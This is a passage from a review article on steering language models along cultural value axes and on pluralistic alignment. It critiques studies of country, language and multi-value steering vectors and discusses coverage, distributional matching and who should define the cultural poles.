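Steering reduced the distance between the model's answers and people's by 5 percent. Random dropout switches off parts of the network at random and averages eight runs. It reduced the distance by 11 percent without any information about the country, probably because less extreme answers score better on this measure. If people spare the young 65 percent of the time and the model does so 95 percent of the time, anything that makes the model less certain brings it closer to them. The small gain from steering is therefore not evidence that the vectors contained anything about the countries.

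The same concern applies to the distances on the Inglehart–Welzel map, since those models also started at an extreme position and most targets were closer to the middle. A fair comparison would tune a random vector's strength for each country as carefully as the cultural vector's.

Country vectors may work better than this baseline suggests. The researchers tried only one layer and one strength, and acknowledge that a wider search might improve the result. They also built the vectors from World Values Survey traits, which have no obvious connection to decisions about whom a car should spare. As a control for their own method, they gave the model the profile of a random other country. The distance grew by only .001 in one model and .018 in another, so most of the method's benefit didn't depend on having the right country. The same control would be useful for steering.

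### Vectors for related cultures and for languages

Countries that share a language are a harder test, because a vector can't succeed just by identifying the language. In *YaPO*, Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about everyday practices in 15 cultures, including four groups of Arabic speakers and three of Portuguese speakers. They compared difference-in-means vectors with vectors trained in a sparse autoencoder's feature space to favour the correct answers. The table shows results for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on questions that named the country.

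| Test | No steering | Difference in means | Trained sparse vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, multiple choice | 21.7% | 21.7% | 24.7% |
| Portuguese, multiple choice | 26.2% | 42.8% | 44.0% |
| Arabic, written answers (0–10) | 3.07 | 2.07 | 3.21 |
| Portuguese, written answers (0–10) | 5.79 | 2.64 | 5.92 |

In Portuguese, the difference-in-means vectors greatly improved multiple-choice answers but cut the scores for written answers by more than half. Serious damage can therefore go undetected in multiple-choice tests. It also didn't show up on MMLU, a general knowledge test, where accuracy stayed within about a point of the unsteered model's 57.6 percent. Dang and colleagues measured both values and general knowledge with multiple-choice answers, and they acknowledge that steering may have harmed longer answers in ways they didn't detect.

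The trained vectors avoided this damage, but their gains in Arabic were small. The score for Morocco rose from 12.6 to 14.0 percent, and the score for Egypt from 43.1 to 47.7. Better answers about Morocco don't prove that a vector is specifically Moroccan. Using Egypt's vector on the Moroccan questions would test that. Because Gemini generated the answers that count as correct, some of them may be stereotypes. The questions test knowledge of customs, and none of them places a culture on a value axis.

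In *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tried an even simpler approach, using a vector to represent each language. They averaged the activations for 1,000 ordinary sentences in the language and subtracted the average for other languages. They tested the steered models on cultural questions, such as which sport men in Ireland most like to watch. The largest gain for a single region was 1.5 percentage points. Average gains for whole configurations stayed below half a point, and some regions did worse. Several Spanish-speaking countries had to share one vector, so the method couldn't distinguish between them.

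This study did include random vectors, and their effects in Qwen2.5-72B were close to zero. The effects of the language vectors varied more and were sometimes clearly harmful. Al Ghussin and colleagues conclude that random disturbance doesn't fully explain these effects. However, they averaged the random results over four vectors, which would halve the spread if the four effects were independent. They also scaled the random vectors to length 1, but their formula for the language vectors doesn't include this step. If the language vectors were longer, they would have larger effects regardless of what they represented.

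### The absence of an east–west axis

None of these studies steers a model between poles labeled "western" and "eastern", and no other published study appears to. The closest is the pilot in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, which steers along individualism–collectivism with features from a sparse autoencoder. Its evidence is a few sample answers. In one, the unsteered answer already ranked interdependence above independence, with a qualification that steering removed. Dang and Masud say they didn't test individualism–collectivism.

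*On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) describes CultureSteer as a way to reduce "Western-centric" bias. CultureSteer uses a separate transformation for each culture, so it has no common axis from west to east.

In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) steer four models towards twelve "Chinese Social Values", which include patriotism, harmony, freedom and the rule of law. The alternative in each dilemma is to put short-term or personal gain ahead of the value, for example by breaking a rule for one's own benefit, rather than to follow a western value. Before steering, most models scored between 80 and 94 out of 100 in both English and Chinese, and steering added about 6 points on average. Most people in Sweden or Brazil would presumably choose many of the same options, so a higher score doesn't mean a model's values have become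 more Chinese.

A researcher could build an east–west direction by averaging country vectors, but it would be hard to interpret. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* found that the features shared by East Asian countries concern Asian ethnicity and places in China. A direction built from them might make a model mention Chinese cities more often without changing its answers about values. Part of the direction might also act as a general instruction to answer as a local would, like the universal vector that Veselovsky and colleagues built. To justify calling the direction "east–west", a study would need to show that it changes answers about values when the text contains no names, places or foods, and that the changes match predictions from surveys of the particular countries.

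## What steering along such axes does to pluralistic alignment

A model that reaches Vietnam's exact position on a cultural map may still serve people in Vietnam badly, because they disagree with one another. Alignment training usually fits a model to the average preference and treats differences between people as noise. Pluralistic alignment aims to make models serve people who hold differing values. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three forms of it, which the dilemma about religious holidays can illustrate:

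- Overton pluralism means that the answer presents every reasonable view of whether a company should replace the holidays with elective ones. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
- Steerable pluralism means that the model answers from a requested perspective, such as that of a devout Catholic.
- Distributional pluralism means that the model supports the change as often as people in a given population do.

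Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review 70 works and set out the evidence that each form needs.

### Several views in one answer

For Overton pluralism, researchers first need a set of views that people support or consider defensible. They can then compute two shares:

coverage = supported views in the answer / all supported views

validity = supported views in the answer / all views in the answer

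Coverage alone isn't enough, because a model can raise it by listing more views, including ones that nobody holds.

A researcher could collect several views by steering the model to each pole of an axis and combining those answers with the unsteered one. Suppose a survey finds five defensible views: keep the holidays, make them elective, add holidays for minority faiths, let each workplace vote, or give everyone more leave. Steering towards "traditional" produces the first view and towards "secular" the second, while the unsteered model proposes a compromise that nobody in the survey supports. The answers then include two of the five views, for 40 percent coverage, and two of the three answers match a view in the survey, for 67 percent validity. Trying more steering strengths would mostly give milder or more emphatic versions of the first two views, because the other three differ from them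 in ways that the axis doesn't represent.

Wu and Bodhwani found only four eligible studies of Overton pluralism, and none measured it for a particular country or social group. Researchers therefore have little evidence about which views people in Turkey, for example, consider defensible.

### Movement towards a requested view

Steering fits the second form best, since it moves a model towards a perspective that someone has chosen. But a large movement can still miss the people it is supposed to represent. Wu and Bodhwani therefore compare the model's distance from the group before and after:

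improvement = distance(unsteered model, group) − distance(steered model, group)

Total variation, one measure of distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. Suppose 50 percent of a country's traditional people support a policy, while the unsteered model supports it 30 percent of the time and the steered model 90 percent. Steering moved the model in the right direction but too far, so its distance from the group grew from 0.2 to 0.4, an improvement of −0.2.

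Wu and Bodhwani also want steering to have little effect on questions that different groups answer alike. If traditional and secular people agree that their town needs a hospital, steering along the traditional-secular axis shouldn't change the model's answer.

### Matching an average and losing the disagreement

Distributional pluralism requires the whole spread of answers to match. Suppose people in a country choose between opposing a policy (−1), having no preference (0) and supporting it (1). These numbers are invented:

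| Source of answers | Oppose | No preference | Support | Average | Distance from country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the country | 45% | 10% | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| Unsteered model | 4% | 60% | 36% | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Steered model | 14.3% | 71.4% | 14.3% | 0 | 0.61 |

If steering changes each option's score in proportion to its position on the axis, the change becomes a multiplication when the model converts scores to probabilities. Here, steering multiplies the weight of "oppose" by 3 and divides the weight of "support" by 3, and the model then rescales the three weights to add up to 100 percent. The steered model takes a side less than a third of the time, compared with nine in ten people in the country. Its average answer matches the country's exactly, but its distribution of answers is further from the country's than before steering.

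No steering strength can fix this. The ratio

(share opposed × share in support) / (share with no preference)²

stays the same whatever the strength, because multiplying one share and dividing the other by the same number cancels. It is 0.04 for the model and 20.25 for the country.

When a question has only two options, as in the dilemmas that Dang and colleagues used, a model that matches the population's average answer also matches the distribution of answers. It can still misrepresent how people combine their answers across questions. Suppose half the population answers yes to two questions and the other half answers no to both. A model that answers yes to each question independently half the time will give one yes and one no half the time, although nobody in the population answers that way.

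A researcher could restore the two camps by steering some answers towards one pole and some towards the other, but choosing how many to steer each way would require data on how people's views are distributed. Sorensen and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions for this reason.

A good match for the country can hide errors about the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two equally large groups choose an option 80 and 20 percent of the time, and a model reverses the two figures. The model matches the population perfectly, but its distance from each group is 0.6. A small distance can also hide a missing answer. If 70, 20 and 10 percent of people choose three answers and the model's shares are 70, 30 and 0, the distance is only 0.1, although the model never gives the answer that 10 percent of people chose.

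Training can erase disagreement more directly than steering does. The method in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) trains a model to prefer each group's most common answer over all others, including those a large minority chose. The paper notes that steerable pluralism doesn't require a model to reproduce disagreement within a group. Omitting that disagreement is reasonable if a user asks for the majority view, but a developer who presents the result as "what traditional people think" hides the minority's answers.

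A model's answers may match a population's distribution of views perfectly and still not expose any user to disagreement. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) distinguishes the spread of answers across all users from the answers one user receives. If an assistant infers each user's position and steers its answers to match, the spread will reflect the population, but each user will hear only their own view.

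### The net steering effect

A person may want a model to emphasise one value without changing its emphasis on others. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, tested this on climate questions with four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and obligations to the future. For each value, they averaged a model's activations over 1,255 questions while it played a character suited to that value, such as an environmental justice advocate, then subtracted the average under a neutral prompt.

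A judge model compared steered and unsteered answers to the same question and chose the one that placed more emphasis on a given value, with ties counting as half. The target effect is how often the steered answer won on the value that Pan and colleagues steered towards, and spillover is how often it won on the other three. A figure of 50 percent means no overall change. Their main measure is

net steering effect = target effect − spillover

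To predict spillover, they scale every direction to length 1 and put the inner products in a matrix G, whose entry in row i and column j is dᵢ·dⱼ. If a user requests emphases w, ordinary steering adds each direction multiplied by its requested emphasis. The movement along the directions is then Gw, which differs from w whenever the directions overlap. Using the weights G⁻¹w instead produces the requested movement, GG⁻¹w = w.

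Take two values whose directions have an inner product of 0.7, and a user who wants only the first, so w = (1, 0). Ordinary steering adds d₁, which also moves the activation 0.7 along d₂. The corrected weights are

1 / (1 − 0.7²) = 1.96 for d₁

−0.7 / (1 − 0.7²) = −1.37 for d₂

Adding 1.96d₁ − 1.37d₂ moves the activation by 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 = 1 along d₁ and by 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 = 0 along d₂. With two values, this is the same as projecting d₂ out of d₁, as one would to remove a confound, and then scaling up the result so that it still moves the activation by 1 along d₁.

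The table gives the results for 200 questions in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

| Directions | Corrected | Target effect | Spillover | Net steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all questions | No | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9% |
| Average over all questions | Yes | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0% |
| Main line of variation | No | 53.3% | 49.6% | 3.7% |
| Main line of variation | Yes | 57.5% | 49.5% | 7.8% |
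| One pair of texts | No | 52.1% | 48.2% | 3.2% |
| One pair of texts | Yes | 53.4% | 46.9% | 6.4% |
| Probe | No | 55.5% | 49.7% | 5.8% |

The correction raised the best net effect from 5.9 to 14.0 percent, mostly by lowering spillover. The target effect rose by only 1.6 points, while spillover fell by 6.5 points, from close to 50 percent, which means no change, to clearly below it. The corrected answers emphasised the other values less than the unsteered model's answers did. This reduction raises the net effect, but a user who asks for more on social justice may not want less on cost. If any change in the other values counted as a side effect, the correction would have made the side effects worse.

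The correction also lengthens the added vector. From the inner products that Pan and colleagues report, the corrected vectors for the four values should be 1.3 to 2.2 times as long as the originals. They describe the new weights as the only change, so they probably didn't shorten the vectors to their original length. In a smaller test with 20 questions, uncorrected steering at 1.7 times the usual strength had about the same target effect as corrected steering at the usual strength (74.4 versus 73.8 percent) and about the same spillover (62.7 versus 63.3 percent). Part of the gain in the main experiment may therefore come from stronger steering. Comparing vectors of equal length would show how much.

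Human raters partly confirmed the results on 240 comparisons. They judged that the steered answer emphasised the target value more 33 percent of the time with the correction and 15 percent without it. For the other values, the rates were 14 percent with the correction and 12 percent without it. Stronger steering could also produce this pattern. These rates don't show how often raters thought the unsteered answer emphasised the other values more, so they can't confirm the drop in spillover.

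The net effect also rose from 2.5 to 7.2 percent in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, from 1.0 to 3.4 percent in a Llama model with 8 billion, and from 2.5 to 14.2 percent on questions about medical ethics. With twelve climate values instead of four, it rose from 6.0 to 17.8 percent. Researchers could apply the same correction to the overlapping vectors for the two Inglehart–Welzel axes. Any remaining spillover would have to come from something other than that overlap.

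### Directions that detect and directions that steer

Pan and colleagues also trained probes to detect which values a question involves. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each value's probe direction was nearly perpendicular to the directions built to steer towards that value, with cosines of 0.01 to 0.09.

This may be partly because the probes detect whether a question involves a value, whereas the steering directions capture how activations change when the model plays a character who emphasises that value. For example, a question about storing nuclear waste involves obligations to future generations even if the answer covers only cost.

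Pan and colleagues conclude that the probe directions detect values but don't cause the model to express them. That fits the 8-billion-parameter model, where steering with these directions had a net effect of 0.1 percent, but in the smaller model the net effect was 5.8 percent, about the same as that of the best uncorrected steering directions. When GPT-4o judged answers to 50 of the questions, the probe directions did better (8.1 against 3.8 percent). The near-perpendicular geometry is well supported, but it doesn't show that a direction that detects a value can't also steer the model.

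For a cultural axis, this means that validating a "traditional" probe doesn't validate a separate "traditional" steering vector.

### When two values are related in people

Correcting for overlap makes sense if the overlap comes from the method. In the climate experiment, a single component accounted for most of the variation among the four steering directions, and all four contained it in similar amounts. Pan and colleagues interpret it as a general tendency to express opinions. Xu and Sun found a similar component in their vectors for ethical theories. A user who asks for social justice has no reason to want this shared component.

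Overlap can also reflect a real relation between values. The directions for social justice and obligations to the future had an inner product of 0.87, perhaps because both values concern people who suffer from others' pollution. When the researchers steered towards obligations to the future, removing the overlap lowered the target effect from 55.0 to 50.9 percent, so the steered answers hardly emphasised that value more than the unsteered ones did.

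Pan and colleagues reply that users who want related values to move together can request both. But when they weighted these two values equally, steering had a net effect of 15.5 percent without the correction and only 3.5 percent with it. Across the pairs they tested, the correction helped when the inner product was 0.62 or less and hurt when it was 0.76 or more. They propose a weaker correction for closely related values but haven't yet tested its effect on answers.

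The right amount of overlap depends on the purpose. If a user asks for more emphasis on religion, there is no reason for the model's answers to also become more patriotic. If a researcher wants to simulate more religious people in a country, and religious people there tend to be prouder of their nation, the model should reproduce that tendency. The inner product between the model's directions is a poor guide to how strong the tendency is, because it may come from shared wording or from a pattern across countries that doesn't hold within that country.

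A researcher could instead remove the overlap between the model's two directions and add back the relation found in a survey. Suppose national pride rises by 0.2 units for each unit of religiosity within the country, and the researcher measures movement along both directions in those units. If the directions have an inner product of 0.7, the request w = (1, 0.2) gives weights of 1.69 and −0.98. These weights move the activation by exactly 1 along the religiosity direction and 0.2 along the national pride direction, but the researcher would still need to check the model's answers.

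### What steering offers

Steering lets a developer set continuous weights, such as 0.7 for social justice and 0.3 for accuracy, and change them without retraining the model. An ordinary instruction doesn't express such a ratio precisely. But Pan and colleagues don't claim that small changes in the weights reliably produce noticeably different answers.

Asking the model to emphasise a value worked about as well as corrected steering. Prompting had a net effect of 16.9 percent on the same 200 questions, not significantly different from the 14.0 percent for corrected steering. The effect of prompting depended heavily on wording, ranging from 12.6 to 29.2 percent for three versions of the request on 50 questions. Combining the simplest prompt with half-strength steering gave 27.7 percent on 100 questions, with about the same writing quality as corrected steering alone. Steering may therefore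 be more useful as an addition to prompting than as a replacement.

Steering may also elicit views that prompting misses. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a model aligned too heavily to one set of values becomes less useful to people who don't share them. In Dang and colleagues' study, a detailed prompt hardly moved Qwen towards Vietnam, while adding steering moved it most of the way. In some languages, steered text was also less stereotyped than text from prompts that named the country. These are good reasons to keep steering available, but neither result shows that people in those countries found the answers more faithful.

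### People the axis leaves out

Steering along an axis lets users choose a position between two poles that the designer has picked. A patriotic atheist, for example, can't express both views on a single scale from "traditional" to "secular". Adding axes helps, but it usually creates more overlap between directions to correct, and data on people who hold each combination of views soon become scarce.

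Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that steering towards broadly defined attributes can stereotype people or "flatten" their views. Peter and Devlin add in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) that cultures emerge from continuing debate among their members. A vector that represents a culture by one average position omits that debate.

Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) raise a related objection from social theory in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*. They argue that steerable pluralism treats disagreement as a problem of control, in which someone specifies a value and the model complies. They also argue that distributional pluralism treats a population as a flat collection of individuals and ignores differences in power and expertise. These differences affect which opinions people express and which ones researchers record.

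They propose representing roles instead of types of people. A clinician, a hospital administrator and a patient advocate have different duties and authority and accept different kinds of evidence. In this system, several copies of a model would argue from such roles, respond to one another's objections and refer unresolved conflicts to a person. The system would record why it chose each role and which data and groups influenced the result, so people could contest those choices.

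This approach could represent a disagreement that has no natural axis, such as whether a hospital should spend money on more nurses or a new scanner. But Ratto and colleagues haven't built or tested the system. A role such as administrator can be as stereotyped as a cultural pole if the model learned about it mainly from novels. Giving more weight to experts is a political decision too. The proposal's main advantage is that it makes such decisions visible.

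### Other ways to represent disagreement

Modular Pluralism, a system that Feng and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines a main model with smaller models that each represent a community, so no community has to fit on a common axis. However, Wu and Bodhwani point out that the system can't recover a view that none of its component models represents. Its results can also depend on how the designer divides people into communities. If three communities are weighted equally, splitting one into two raises its combined weight from a third to a half, even if no one's views change.

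*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) trains a single model to present several views, rewarding it for covering the views in a reference set and for not repeating itself. An algorithm pairs each view in the answer with at most one reference view, so a vague sentence can't count as covering several reference views. In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the average coverage score was 27.2 percent when the prompt asked for several perspectives and 46.7 percent after training. The trained model also scored 19.1 percent higher than Modular Pluralism, in relative terms.

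Coverage fell from 54.6 percent on questions with five reference views to 42.3 percent on questions with ten. A language model generated the original reference views and people later reviewed them, so training may not reward a view that the generating model missed. Even so, this method addresses Overton pluralism directly, unlike steering along one axis.

To pursue distributional pluralism, developers can train a model on the full spread of survey answers instead of each group's most common answer. This can preserve minority answers, but it can't teach the model about options the survey didn't offer.

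*VALUEFLOW* (2026) addresses another weakness of steering, the lack of a fixed meaning for a strength of 0.5. It measures how strongly an answer expresses a value by ranking the answer against texts of known intensity. Tests on ten models and four theories of values found that some values are easier to steer towards than others, and found regularities in how requests for several values combine. With such a scale, users could see how strongly an answer expresses a value, although they might still object to how the scale defines that value.

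### Who defines the poles

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who label examples often apply values chosen by project managers and clients. Similarly, the 65 people in Vietnam who answered Dang and colleagues' dilemmas didn't define what counted as traditional.

Consulting people doesn't necessarily give them influence. Peter and Devlin describe a project in which about 1,000 Americans helped draft principles for Anthropic's models. The company adopted only one of the principles the public voted for, although it acknowledged that its own list overlapped little with the public's. Peter and Devlin want communities to have power over the model as well as a chance to comment.

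Community members may also reject a choice between two sides. For *LIVS* (2025), a dataset for designing public spaces, local people helped define the criteria for comparing designs. About half of the comparisons came out neutral. Anyone who builds a cultural axis should likewise let people say that neither pole fits, and count how often they do.

People who hold the views at each pole have the best claim to define that pole, but they will sometimes disagree. A developer could publish the examples used to define each pole, let people on each side challenge the ones that misrepresent them, and report the disputes that remain. Someone must still decide which poles to offer, since few people would want a company to offer steering towards racial hatred.

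Users should be able to object when a company steers a model on their behalf, and so should people who never use it. Ziems and colleagues give the example of patients whose doctors use a model to write clinical notes. If a hospital steered that model towards "traditional" values, the notes might describe an unmarried patient differently, and the patient would be unlikely to notice. On Messick's view of validity, such harm could count against the measure itself. A reader can recognise and challenge the instruction "write from a traditional perspective", but can't tell what a list of 4,096 numbers does unless the developer discloses how they built it.
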